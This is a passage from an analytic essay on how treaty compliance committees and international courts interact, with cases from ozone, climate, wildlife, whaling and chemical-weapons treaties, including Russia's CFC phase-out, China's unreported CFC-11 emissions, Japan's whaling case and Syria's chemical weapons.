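A committee and a court may treat a state's excuses differently. The Montreal committee can take a war or a volcanic eruption into account without deciding its legal effect. A court might have to decide whether the event was *force majeure*, which the International Law Commission's 2001 articles define as an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes performance materially impossible. A lack of money or staff would rarely qualify. If State A could not afford an office to collect its training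 figures, a committee might recommend a grant, while a court would probably find a breach unless the treaty made allowance for poor states.

Some obligations require a state to make an effort, not guarantee a result. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) explains that a state breaches the general duty to prevent serious environmental harm only if it fails to take all the measures in its power, so harm alone does not prove a breach. When private companies cause the emissions, the question is whether the state regulated them with proper care. A committee could find that a state had missed its target without answering most of that question.

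### The 2025 climate opinion

The UN General Assembly requested that same advisory opinion in 2023, and the Court delivered it on 23 July 2025. It is the Court's fullest statement on whether a treaty's own procedures replace the general law of state responsibility. Under that law, a state that breaches an obligation must stop the breach and repair the harm. Governments disagreed about whether this still applied to climate change. China, Russia and others argued that the climate treaties were a specialised regime that superseded other obligations, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The Court separately rejected the argument that the treaties had also displaced the rules on the consequences of a breach.

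It began with a test. States can agree on special consequences for breaching a treaty, but the general rules give way only where the two actually conflict, or where the parties' intention to exclude the general rules is discernible. The Court then looked for such an intention in three provisions of the Paris Agreement:

- Article 8 deals with loss and damage from climate change. When governments adopted the Agreement, they also decided that this article gives no basis for liability or compensation. The Court concluded that Article 8 concerns cooperation and does not exclude liability under the general rules.
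- Article 15 sets up the compliance committee. The Court held that the committee has no power to settle disputes or provide remedies, and no capacity to determine state responsibility. It found nothing in Article 15 that clearly excluded the general rules.
- Article 24 adopts the dispute clause of the 1992 climate convention. That clause prescribes no special rules for judges or arbitrators, so they would apply the general ones.

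The Court added that several states had declared, when they joined the climate treaties, that the general rules continued to apply. It concluded that those "well-established rules" determine responsibility for breaches of the treaties. It also said that it was describing a general legal framework, and that only a separate case could establish whether a particular state was responsible.

The opinion goes further than a "without prejudice" clause, because the Court found that the general rules survived even though the Paris provisions it examined did not expressly preserve them. The argument for their survival was stronger because the committee has no power to provide remedies, which makes it poorly suited to replace the law that does. If a treaty had a more powerful committee, its parties might have a better case that they meant the committee to be exclusive.

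The Court also held that any party to the climate treaties may invoke another's responsibility for breaching the treaties' main obligations to limit emissions, but it did not give any party a new way to sue. No two states have accepted the Court's jurisdiction under the climate convention's own clause, so a state can be legally responsible for a breach that no court has the authority to rule on.

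### Koskenniemi's warning

In *Breach of Treaty or Non-Compliance?* (1992), on the enforcement of the Montreal Protocol, the Finnish international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi argued that soft procedures may weaken legal responsibility when they replace formal ones in practice. If each failure to comply leads to a discussion about help and timetables, governments may come to treat the obligation itself as negotiable.

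If the parties had approved the slow plan that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines first offered, for example, it would have been unclear whether exceeding the HFC limit in the meantime was still a breach that another party could complain about. Under the 2001 articles, a state loses the right to invoke responsibility if it has validly waived its claim or acquiesced in the claim's lapse. A party that had voted for the plan might face the argument that it had done so, although a "without prejudice" clause would help it to reply.

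The usual answer to Koskenniemi is that committees deal with failures no state would litigate. No government is likely to go to the ICJ over Zambia's typing error, and few states could use the ozone convention's ICJ clause anyway. Legal responsibility that no state invokes had little effect even before the committee existed. In *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (1996), Victor assessed the procedure after its first six years and concluded that its committee had already played a central role in managing individual cases. The procedure is also stricter than it looked in 1992, since the parties have now suspended North Korea's trade in HCFCs.

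This answer is convincing for late reports and small excesses, but less so for a serious and deliberate violation that another state would want to take to court, because the other parties could cite the committee's unfinished work as a reason to wait. The climate opinion rules out one version of Koskenniemi's fear, that a committee like the Paris one displaces legal responsibility, but it cannot make governments describe a violation as a breach.

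### What a state tells the committee

Information given to a committee may later become evidence in court. The ICJ has no general rule against such material and decides for itself how much weight to give it. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, it held that statements by senior officials are especially valuable when they acknowledge facts unfavourable to their own state, and may amount to a form of admission. A party's report that it has exceeded a limit fits that description well. In the climate opinion, the Court explained that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to emissions, and it cited the emissions information that states must submit.

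Settlement offers may have more protection. The ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, held in the *Chorzów Factory* case in the 1920s that it could not take account of admissions or proposals made in direct negotiations that had failed. In 2019 the ICJ likened the CERD committee's procedure to negotiation, so a state could argue that the same protection covers offers it makes there. The argument would not work for an annual data report, which a state owes whether or not it is in a dispute.

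A government that expects to be sued at the ICJ has a reason to tell the compliance committee less. But it may also take the committee more seriously if the alternative is a court case. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether admitting a problem makes a lawsuit more or less likely than hiding it does.

Suppose State A has failed to meet an obligation and is deciding whether to admit it. If it does, it receives assistance worth A, but there is a probability d that another state sues, at a cost to State A of J. If it stays silent, it receives nothing, and the others discover the failure with probability p. Discovery costs it R in embarrassment and leads to a lawsuit with probability c. State A does better to admit the failure when

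A + pR > (d − pc)J

Suppose the grant is worth $6 million, the embarrassment of being caught costs $2 million, a lawsuit costs $20 million, and the chance of discovery is 30 percent. If the other parties are 50 percent likely to sue whether State A comes forward or is caught, the left side is $6.6 million and the right side is $7 million, so State A keeps quiet. Without a court, it would have told the committee and taken the grant. If the others instead sue only 10 percent of the states that come forward, but still sue half of those they catch, the right side falls to −$1 million, and the court gives State A an extra reason to be honest. Raising the chance of discovery to 90 percent would also make honesty the better choice, even if the others sued half of the states that came forward.

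Good verification and restraint towards states that report themselves could thus make what would otherwise discourage candour encourage it. The model leaves out domestic politics, and no government knows these probabilities precisely, but the model suggests that the danger is greatest where a state holds information that outsiders cannot easily obtain.

There is little evidence for either effect. On 5 July 2018, less than four weeks after Qatar sued, the UAE announced that Qataris already living there did not need permission to stay. It had not yet replied to the committee, which had received Qatar's complaint almost four months earlier. This timing suggests the Court case had some influence, though the UAE may have had other reasons.

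The same dispute also shows how litigation can take over a committee's work. In its replies of November 2018, January 2019 and March 2019, the UAE asked the committee to dismiss the complaint on grounds of jurisdiction or admissibility. Three days after the last reply, it asked the Court to order Qatar to withdraw the complaint. The UAE was on such bad terms with Qatar that it might have done much the same without a pending case, so the episode is weak evidence that the lawsuit made it less cooperative.

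The Montreal Protocol's long experience with self-reporting is not much help here, because nearly all its parties are safe from an ICJ case under the ozone convention's dispute settlement clause. Israel, for example, could admit its excess without giving any other party a way to sue it under that clause. Governments can also be less than candid when litigation is unlikely. Under the International Health Regulations, states tend to overrate their own capacities. Pride, optimism and poor data could all explain this, and keeping disputes away from the Court would not remove any of them.

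## What the combination has achieved in environmental treaties

No court has ruled on a breach of the Montreal Protocol, although its parties have been dealing with breaches for more than thirty years. Their first serious test came in 1995, when Russia warned that it could not stop producing and consuming CFCs and related chemicals by 1 January 1996, the deadline for industrialised countries. Russia was also the main supplier to the other countries emerging from communism, so if it failed to comply, they could easily have failed too.

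### Russia's five extra years

Russia pointed out that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had joined the Montreal Protocol, and called the Soviet collapse a case of *force majeure*. It asked for money, up to five more years, and no new limits on its exports. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) concluded that Russia used the legal arguments to win sympathy rather than to leave the treaty. As a non-party, Russia would have lost the right to sell CFCs to developing countries, which could still buy them legally.

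The parties offered Russia the terms in *Decision VII/18*, published by the UN Environment Programme, instead of formally extending the deadline. Russia had to report every year on its progress and its trade in the chemicals, and explain how it would enforce its trade rules. If questions arose about its reports or conduct, aid payments would depend on Russia resolving those questions with the Implementation Committee. Russia could keep exporting the chemicals to industrialised parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States, such as Belarus and Ukraine, but had to ensure that they did not resell them.

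Werksman calls the trade terms an ambiguous compromise. They implied a ban on exports to other industrialised countries and did not mention direct sales to developing countries. Some developing countries, which competed with Russia for those sales, had wanted a complete ban. Russia objected and demanded a vote, but the parties adopted the decision "by consensus", relying on the Secretariat's view that a single objector could not prevent consensus. If the Aarhus parties had followed that practice in 2017, the EU could not have held up the finding against it.

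In 1996 Russia consumed 13,955 weighted tonnes of chemicals that it should have stopped consuming, according to UNEP's *Decision X/26*. The parties nevertheless agreed in 1998 to treat it as a party in good standing as long as it kept to a new timetable, and warned that they might otherwise act to cut off its supply of CFCs. Russia missed its targets for both 1999 and 2000, as UNEP's *Decision XIV/35* records, but the parties did not carry out the threat. Russia closed its CFC production on 20 December 2000, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and its figures for 2001 confirmed a complete phase-out, after the five years that the parties had declined to grant formally.

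Foreign donors paid for much of this. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) puts grants from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international environmental fund, at $52.4 million, and Russian companies added $24.3 million. The GEF money included $7.8 million towards a separate scheme of about $26 million to close the factories that made the chemicals, and ten donor countries supplied the rest of that scheme's funding. According to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*, the factories were compensated only after inspectors had confirmed the closures, and the World Bank planned to monitor them for another five years.

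The closure scheme cost about 90 cents for each kilogram of annual production it ended. But production had doubled while the scheme was taking shape, from 14,196 weighted tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000. Stockpiling before the closure probably explains some of the increase. The World Bank rated the project's outcome satisfactory but the Russian government's performance unsatisfactory. One maker of medical sprays accepted new equipment and continued to use CFCs.

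Russia's case was the largest, but it was not unusual. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine had joined its 1995 warning, and the parties dealt with Ukraine separately in UNEP's *Decision VII/19*. According to the GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2010), 15 of the 18 former communist countries that received GEF money broke the Protocol in at least one year between 1995 and 2006. Until 1999, every case of non-compliance before the Committee involved a former communist country.

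### What the money bought

The 18 countries together consumed about 304,000 weighted tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1986, about 21,000 in 1996 and 1,665 in 2007. About 94 percent of the fall had happened by 1996, before most of the GEF's $183 million arrived. The main cause was economic collapse. Russia admitted that it had met its obligations up to 1995 because its factories had stopped working, not because of its policies.

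The stronger claim for the funding is that it prevented a rebound in consumption. In Russia, national income and consumption of the chemicals fell almost in step until the GEF project began, with a correlation of 0.98. From 1997 to 2000 the correlation was −0.68, because income eventually recovered while consumption fell. The GEF's evaluators saw the same change in Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan and thought it reasonable to credit the projects. However, the second Russian figure is based on only four years of data, and the evaluators had no control group of comparable countries without funding. Some companies also paid for their own conversion. In some cases the GEF financed only 30 percent of a country's phase-out but counted all of it in its results.

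The countries faced other pressures too. Nine of the 18 later joined the EU and had to adopt its stricter laws on these chemicals. They banned imports of CFCs between 1994 and 2001. Most of the other nine did so between 2000 and 2008, although Russia had a ban from 1995.

The Multilateral Fund's money often reached developing countries years before any legal limit applied to them, which helps in comparing the effects of funding and legal limits. Brazil began to receive support in 1991 and Cameroon in 1992, and both then increased their CFC imports, perhaps to build up stocks. Brazil's consumption started to fall steadily only in 2000, just after the Protocol froze developing countries' use of CFCs. The evaluators concluded that legal limits were probably the main cause of the decline in both countries. In Egypt, consumption fell from 1994, well before the freeze, and the evaluators gave most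 of the credit to the Fund.

Cheap substitutes mattered at least as much as the size of the grants. Russia's aerosol factories could replace CFCs with hydrocarbon gases, and five such projects achieved 88 percent of the World Bank's target for the country at an average of $3.38 per kilogram. In refrigerator repair, where many workshops each use small amounts of CFCs, projects run by two UN agencies in other former communist countries cost an average of $34.60 per kilogram. Assistance worked best where a factory could change its technology once and had no reason to change back. Of 71 companies the evaluators surveyed, 54 were still in business in 2009.

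The Multilateral Fund has provided more than $4 billion since 1991, including $150 million that it promised China in 1999 for closing its CFC plants. For 2024 to 2026 the parties agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest budget so far, according to IISD, a policy institute.

### Corrected figures and trade limits

In the early 1990s, only about half of the Protocol's parties fully met their duty to report. By July 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, every party had reported its data for all years up to 2023, and only Armenia's figures for 2024 were missing. Much of this improvement is due to the Fund, which pays for national ozone offices and for help with the data.

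Many of the Committee's successes also came from better data. Sixteen parties appeared to have exceeded a limit in 2024. Six then submitted corrected data and two obtained a new baseline, which removed half the cases without any party having to use less of a chemical. Zambia, for instance, had counted refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately.

Israel cut its HCFCs from 4.33 tonnes in 2024 to 0.47 tonnes in 2025. Most of the cut came while its emergency order lifting import limits was in force. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines got back under its HFC limit in 2025 by restricting imports, but repair workshops ran short of HFCs and it raised the quota again for 2026. The country now promises to return to compliance by 2027, so the Committee's refusal to accept its first plan may have brought compliance forward by several years.

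Trade limits have a more uneven record. The ban on trade with non-parties gave states a strong reason to join. The Secretariat detected no such trade in 2024 or 2025, which is easy to achieve now that every state is a party. The ban can still matter when a state has not accepted a later amendment, but only if exporters respect it. Kazakhstan had not accepted the amendments on HCFCs, so other parties should have stopped selling it those chemicals in 2004. It imported more than its limit every year until 2007, and it is still working through a plan that runs to 2030.

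The suspension of HCFC trade with North Korea may have even less effect, because no party had reported exporting HCFCs there since 2021. North Korea's own figures imply imports of about 30 tonnes in 2024. Either those figures are wrong or someone was already supplying the country without reporting the trade. Such a supplier would have little reason to obey the new ban.

The suspension did prompt a response from North Korea, which in December 2025 called it "wholly unacceptable" and repeated that it had not received the help its plan depended on. North Korea later told the Secretariat that UN Security Council sanctions had blocked the aid, and the UN agencies that had worked there confirmed that the sanctions had ended their projects. The parties had foreseen this difficulty in 2020, when they made aid subject to Security Council resolutions, as the Ozone Secretariat records. By July 2026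 North Korea had not reported its 2025 figures. The Committee asked it to keep a channel of communication open and told the Secretariat to examine what help the sanctions still allow.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The most serious known violation of the Montreal Protocol was discovered without any report to the Committee. CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, breaks down slowly and at a fairly predictable rate, so scientists can estimate global emissions by adding the amount that has broken down to the change in the atmospheric total. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012 but only half as fast since then. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

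Changes in winds could have produced part of this pattern, so Montzka's team looked for other signs of new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 also rose and fell with other industrial gases in air arriving from eastern Asia.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the location using measurements from Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where polluted air arrives in short bursts. They ran weather models backwards to trace where the air had come from. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Too few stations monitored the rest of the world to locate the remainder.

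The Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, admitted using CFC-11. Cheap substitutes had helped countries give up CFCs in the 1990s, but CFC-11 was now cheaper than the legal alternative, whose supply the Protocol was also restricting, and the lower price tempted companies to use it again.

The formal compliance procedure contributed little. No party filed a complaint against China, and the parties never found it in non-compliance. China's reported production was within its limits, and a measurement of regional emissions does not show which factory made the chemical or when. The parties instead asked their scientific and technical advisers to investigate, and the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reviewed the history of CFC-11 production and its phase-out (TEAP, 2019). The Multilateral Fund, which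 had paid China to close its plants, pressed China for better monitoring. China inspected more than a thousand companies and closed illegal producers.

Emissions then fell quickly. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 level. A companion study found that eastern China's emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level. The timing strongly suggests that public exposure and Chinese enforcement ended most of the illegal production. Diplomatic pressure and the Fund's influence probably helped, but nobody has measured how much.

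Discovering the problem had still taken about six years, and it might have taken far longer without stations downwind of the source. The Fund has since set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring, the part of the system that failed. That sum is small compared with the cost of closing factories.

### Kyoto's penalties and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Its compliance committee had a facilitative branch to advise states and an enforcement branch to penalise them. The facilitative branch did very little. In 2006 South Africa, on behalf of the developing countries, raised the cases of 15 states that had not filed a required progress report, and the branch's members could not agree whether to take up most of the cases.

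The enforcement branch was much more active. It opened cases against eight states over the way they calculated or recorded their emissions and allowances, and found seven of them in non-compliance. It dropped the eighth case, against Canada, after Canada set up the missing register. The main penalty was suspending a state's right to trade emission allowances. Greece lost that right in April 2008 because its system for estimating emissions was inadequate. It repaired the system and was trading again from November. Croatia claimed a more generous baseline and lost. It appealed to the conference of all the parties but later withdrew the appeal.

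These states had something to lose and could correct the fault in months. Canada's larger problem was its emissions, which it had promised to cut to 6 percent below their 1990 level but which were about 17 percent above it in 2009. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was leaving the Protocol, and its environment minister put the cost of complying at 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly to buy other countries' allowances. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the period ended, so the enforcement branch never ruled on whether Canada had met its target.

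Canada might also have faced little penalty if it had stayed in. The penalty for missing a target was to deduct the excess, plus 30 percent, from the state's allowance for the next period. A state could avoid this by refusing to accept a target for that period. Japan and Russia refused, though both had met their first target.

Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen calculated in 2016 that all 36 countries that remained fully in the Kyoto Protocol had complied, nine of them only by using allowances or credits from abroad. Compliance was easier because the former communist countries had a huge surplus of allowances after their industries collapsed in the 1990s, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions elsewhere. The United States never joined, and Canada, which faced the highest bill, left. The Kyoto record therefore fits the warning by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that good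 compliance may mean only that a treaty required little of the countries that stayed in it.

### Reports under Paris and Cartagena

The Paris Agreement's committee has so far dealt mainly with missing documents. Only 13 of the 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for new national climate plans. By July 2026, 45 had still not submitted one, according to Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). Oman has since published its plan.

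The committee cannot take credit for most of this improvement. Many governments were preparing for the UN climate summit in Brazil in November 2025, where arriving without a plan would have been embarrassing. The committee wrote repeatedly to the states that were late, and twelve never explained the delay. Its members have disagreed at two consecutive meetings about whether to name those twelve publicly. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's Committee, it has not used publicity and has had no money to offer, so it is unsurprising that its reminders have less effect.

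The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, is probably the closest precedent for a technology treaty. It regulates trade in living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds, and requires exporters to obtain the importing country's consent before they first ship organisms intended for release into the environment. Its committee of 15 experts can advise states, recommend assistance and ask for an action plan, and it can issue a caution through the conference of the parties.

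For years the committee had almost nothing to do, because states neither reported themselves nor complained about each other. In 2010 the parties changed the rules to let it act when a state failed to file its national report or filed one that revealed difficulties. This change, together with funding for preparing the reports, seems to have worked for a while, and 143 of 161 parties filed in the next round. Fewer filed in the round after that, probably in part because funding came late.

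Filing a report is also much easier than regulating a technology. More than ten years after the Protocol came into force, only about half of its parties had the necessary laws and administrative systems fully in place, although the GEF had helped over a hundred countries design them. A country with few biologists and no testing laboratory cannot do much with a model law. The committee could identify such gaps but had no money to fill them. It also had no authority over the United States, Canada and Argentina, three of the largest growers of genetically modified crops, because none of them had joined.

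### Trade suspensions under CITES

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), a wildlife treaty from 1973, uses harsher measures than these. Its Standing Committee, a group of states that acts between the main conferences, can recommend that all parties stop trading with a state in some or all of the species the treaty covers. The usual reasons are inadequate laws, missing reports and poor control of exports. The recommendation is not strictly binding, but importing countries generally follow it.

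In 1991, after Thailand had gone years without an adequate wildlife law, the CITES Standing Committee called for a suspension of wildlife trade with the country. Thailand passed a law in 1992, and the suspension ended after about a year. Italy, one of the few rich countries to have faced a suspension, tightened its enforcement in the 1990s. The threat of sanctions can be enough, as it was in 2015, when Thailand adopted controls on its domestic ivory market as a deadline approached.

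The best recent example is Mexico, which had failed to stop illegal fishing for the totoaba, a large fish whose swim bladder sells for thousands of dollars in China. The nets also drown the vaquita, the world's rarest porpoise. In March 2023 CITES told its parties to stop all commercial trade with Mexico in CITES-listed species, which threatened exports such as crocodile leather. The suspension ended after 17 days, once Mexico had produced an acceptable action plan, but only about ten vaquitas remained and illegal fishing continued.

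Guinea had less to lose from a trade suspension. CITES suspended commercial trade with it in 2013, after criminals had used Guinean permits to export chimpanzees and other apes, and the suspension was still in force a decade later. Guinea had little legal wildlife trade, and the officials and smugglers who profited from false permits did not depend on that trade. A suspension works best against a government that has valuable legal exports and enough control over its officials to correct the violations.

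### Whaling in the Antarctic

The ICJ has never issued a judgment in a case brought under the dispute clauses of the ozone, climate or biodiversity conventions. Those clauses also apply to the Montreal, Kyoto, Paris and Cartagena agreements. CITES does not mention the Court and provides for arbitration only if both sides agree. Nicaragua accused Costa Rica of violating the biodiversity convention in a case about a road beside their border river, but the Court had jurisdiction under a Latin American treaty on settling disputes rather than the convention. The Court rejected that claim in 2015.

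Whaling shows what a judgment can add to a conservation treaty. The 1946 whaling convention has no ICJ clause. Its governing body, the International Whaling Commission, set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the mid-1980s. However, Article VIII of the convention lets a government license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan used it to continue hunting in the Antarctic. The Commission repeatedly asked Japan to stop or to use methods that did not kill whales, but these requests were not binding and Japan did not follow them.

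On 31 May 2010 Australia took Japan to the ICJ, relying on both states' optional clause declarations. Japan objected that the case fell under an exclusion in Australia's declaration for disputes about maritime boundaries and the use of disputed waters, because Australia claims part of the Antarctic and the sea beside it. The judges unanimously rejected the objection, because the case was about Japan's duties under the whaling convention and would have been the same whoever owned the waters. New Zealand intervened to give its view of the convention.

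Japan also argued that each government decides for itself what counts as scientific research. The Court accepted that a government has some discretion but held that calling a programme scientific did not settle the question. It asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable given its stated scientific aims. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether Japanese officials were sincere, which would have been much harder to prove.

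Japan's programme, known as JARPA II, aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Since 2005 it had killed about 3,600 minkes, only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, yet Japan had not changed the research plan to match. Japan had hardly considered whether smaller samples or non-lethal methods would do, and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. Both sides called scientists as witnesses, and opposing lawyers cross-examined them, which gave the judges better evidence than in *Pulp Mills*.

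On 31 March 2014 the Court held by twelve votes to four that the programme was not "for purposes of scientific research" and that Japan had broken the limits on commercial whaling. It ordered Japan to revoke the existing permits and to issue no more under that programme. Australia had not asked for provisional measures, and the Japanese fleet killed about 790 more minke whales in the four Antarctic seasons between the filing and the judgment.

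| Antarctic season | Minke whales killed | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 853 | First season of JARPA II |
| 2013–14 | 251 | Last season before the judgment |
| 2014–15 | 0 | Japan cancels the hunt |
| 2015–16 to 2018–19 | 333 a year | New research programme |
| From 2019–20 | 0 | Japan has left the convention |

Japan accepted the judgment and suspended its Antarctic whaling for one season. The Commission also adopted a resolution asking its scientists to apply the Court's criteria when reviewing new research plans. An expert panel then concluded that Japan had not shown a need to kill whales for its next programme, but the fleet sailed in December 2015. The new target of 333 minkes a year was well below the old one, but higher than the last catch before the judgment. Whether the new programme would have passed the Court's test is uncertain. In October 2015 Japan had changed its optional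 clause declaration to exclude disputes over research on living resources of the sea, so Australia could not bring the question back to the Court.

The compliance procedure of another treaty, CITES, was still available. Japan was also killing sei whales for research in the North Pacific and selling the meat. CITES forbids a party to land this species from the high seas for mainly commercial purposes, and in October 2018 its Standing Committee found that Japan was breaking this rule. The committee did not need Japan's consent to examine the matter, and Japan faced a possible trade suspension if it refused to comply. Japan agreed to stop landing the whales.

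Two months later Japan announced it would leave the whaling convention. It ended its Antarctic hunt and, from July 2019, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, where the CITES rule on landings from the high seas does not apply. Australia had succeeded in getting the whalers out of the Antarctic, but Japan was no longer bound by the ban on commercial whaling that Australia had gone to court to enforce.

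## What the combination has achieved in arms-control treaties

An arms-control treaty requires a government to give up weapons it may badly want to keep. A breach is therefore more likely to be deliberate and secret than a missed ozone target is, which makes these treaties a harder test of both advice and litigation. The treaties can fail at three points. In a failure of detection, the other parties do not notice a breach or cannot prove it. In a failure of decision, they have good evidence but cannot agree to act on it. In a failure of consequence, they act but the offender continues the breach.

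Two organisations do most of the inspecting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Case | When others learned of it | Formal decision | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Suspicion from 1979, defectors from 1989 | None | None under the treaty |
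| North Korean plutonium | 1992 | IAEA Board, 1993 | UN sanctions from 2006 |
| Iranian uranium enrichment | 2002 | IAEA Board, 2005 | UN sanctions from 2006 |
| Syrian chemical weapons after 2013 | 2014 | OPCW Council, 2016 and 2020 | Loss of voting rights, 2021 |
| Russian cruise missile | Public US accusation in 2014 | None | US withdrawal from the treaty, 2019 |

Except in the Soviet case, most of the known delay came after detection.

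### Three articles on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties. They meet once a year as a Conference and elect an Executive Council of 41 states, which oversees compliance between meetings. A Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets one party ask another about anything that casts doubt on its compliance. The other party must answer within ten days. A party can also send its question through the Council, which must pass it on within 24 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can call for a group of experts, and the party that asked can request a special session of the Council. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, that party can request a special session of the whole Conference.

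Any party can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another party's territory. The OPCW needs to give only 12 hours' notice before its team arrives. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Under the MIRI agreement, by contrast, the Council must approve an inspection before it can go ahead.

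The inspected state may shield equipment and data unrelated to the treaty. If the request was abusive, the Council considers whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, sets out the responses to non-compliance. The Council first asks the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state misses the deadline, the Conference can suspend some of its rights under the treaty. Where prohibited activities could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures to all parties. It must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

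Under Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Settlement of Disputes*, two parties can take their disagreement to the ICJ "by mutual consent". The Conference and the Council can each ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorises it. The article is without prejudice to Articles IX and XII. In *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019) interprets this as a safeguard against a state using a legal dispute to get round the compliance procedures. Trapp advised on the treaty's negotiation and then worked for the OPCW for 13 years.

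### Late paperwork and late destruction

The early breaches were administrative. By the end of 1999, nearly a third of the parties' initial declarations were still missing, and the United States was late in passing its implementing law and declaring its chemical industry. OPCW staff visited capitals to encourage governments and, where they could, collected the declarations on the spot. They avoided the word "non-compliance" so as not to antagonise anyone. In 2003 the parties gave themselves two years to put the necessary laws and offices in place. Ten years later, 97 of them, about half, had still not finished. Trapp considers the approach slow and expensive but thinks it built lasting capacity, much as Chayes and Chayes would predict.

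The missed destruction deadline was more serious. The treaty required parties to destroy all their chemical weapons by April 2007 and allowed extensions to April 2012 at the latest. By then the United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its declared stockpile and Russia about 62 percent. Both would be in breach of a central obligation for years.

The Conference had prepared for this in December 2011. It told the states concerned to set a completion date, report regularly and receive visits from the Council. It did not amend the treaty, which according to Trapp would have "normalized" the breach, and it did not invoke Article XII, because a threat of sanctions might have damaged cooperation. The decision uses the word "compliance" only twice, both times in the preamble. A legal study, *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2017),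 describes the arrangement as an informal non-compliance procedure. Russia finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2017, and the United States finished in 2023, eleven years late.

This is probably the best evidence in arms control for patient supervision. It also partly answers Koskenniemi, because the parties gave the late states more time without pretending they were on time. But both states had declared their stockpiles and inspectors could watch them shrink, so we can learn little from the arrangement about a government that wants to keep its weapons.

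### Syria before and after Assad

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, while the United States was threatening air strikes. Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for removing Syria's chemical weapons, and the Security Council made it binding. A joint UN and OPCW mission eliminated the declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in roughly a year, during a civil war. Inspectors later verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities (OPCW 2026).

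By 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks, and doubts about what Syria had left out of its declaration. No party asked for a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Director-General instead set up two teams with the Syrian government's agreement, one to establish whether chemical weapons had been used and the other to examine the declaration.

The Council's voting rule does not explain this caution, because Syria's supporters were far short of the 31 votes they needed to stop an inspection. The 2013 plan for Syria also let any party name a suspicious site for inspection, without the Council being able to prevent it, and no party used that provision either. Trapp thinks governments feared the political risk and the possibility that a botched inspection would discredit the procedure itself. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari offer a simpler explanation in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial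 Intelligence?*, that challenge inspections go unused when the suspect has a great power's backing, as Syria had Russia's. Trapp reports that no party had ever requested a challenge inspection as of 2019, and none is known to have done so since.

Relying on Syria's consent left the two teams without terms of reference negotiated among the parties, so Syria and Russia could attack the teams' methods as well as their conclusions.

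In 2015 the Security Council created another joint team to identify who was responsible. It blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In June 2018 the Convention's parties voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify perpetrators in Syria. Some states still argue that this decision amounted to amending the treaty.

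The new investigators reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, along with any others it had, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The vote was 29 to 3 with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The decision needed the votes of two thirds of all Council members, or 28, so it would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained.

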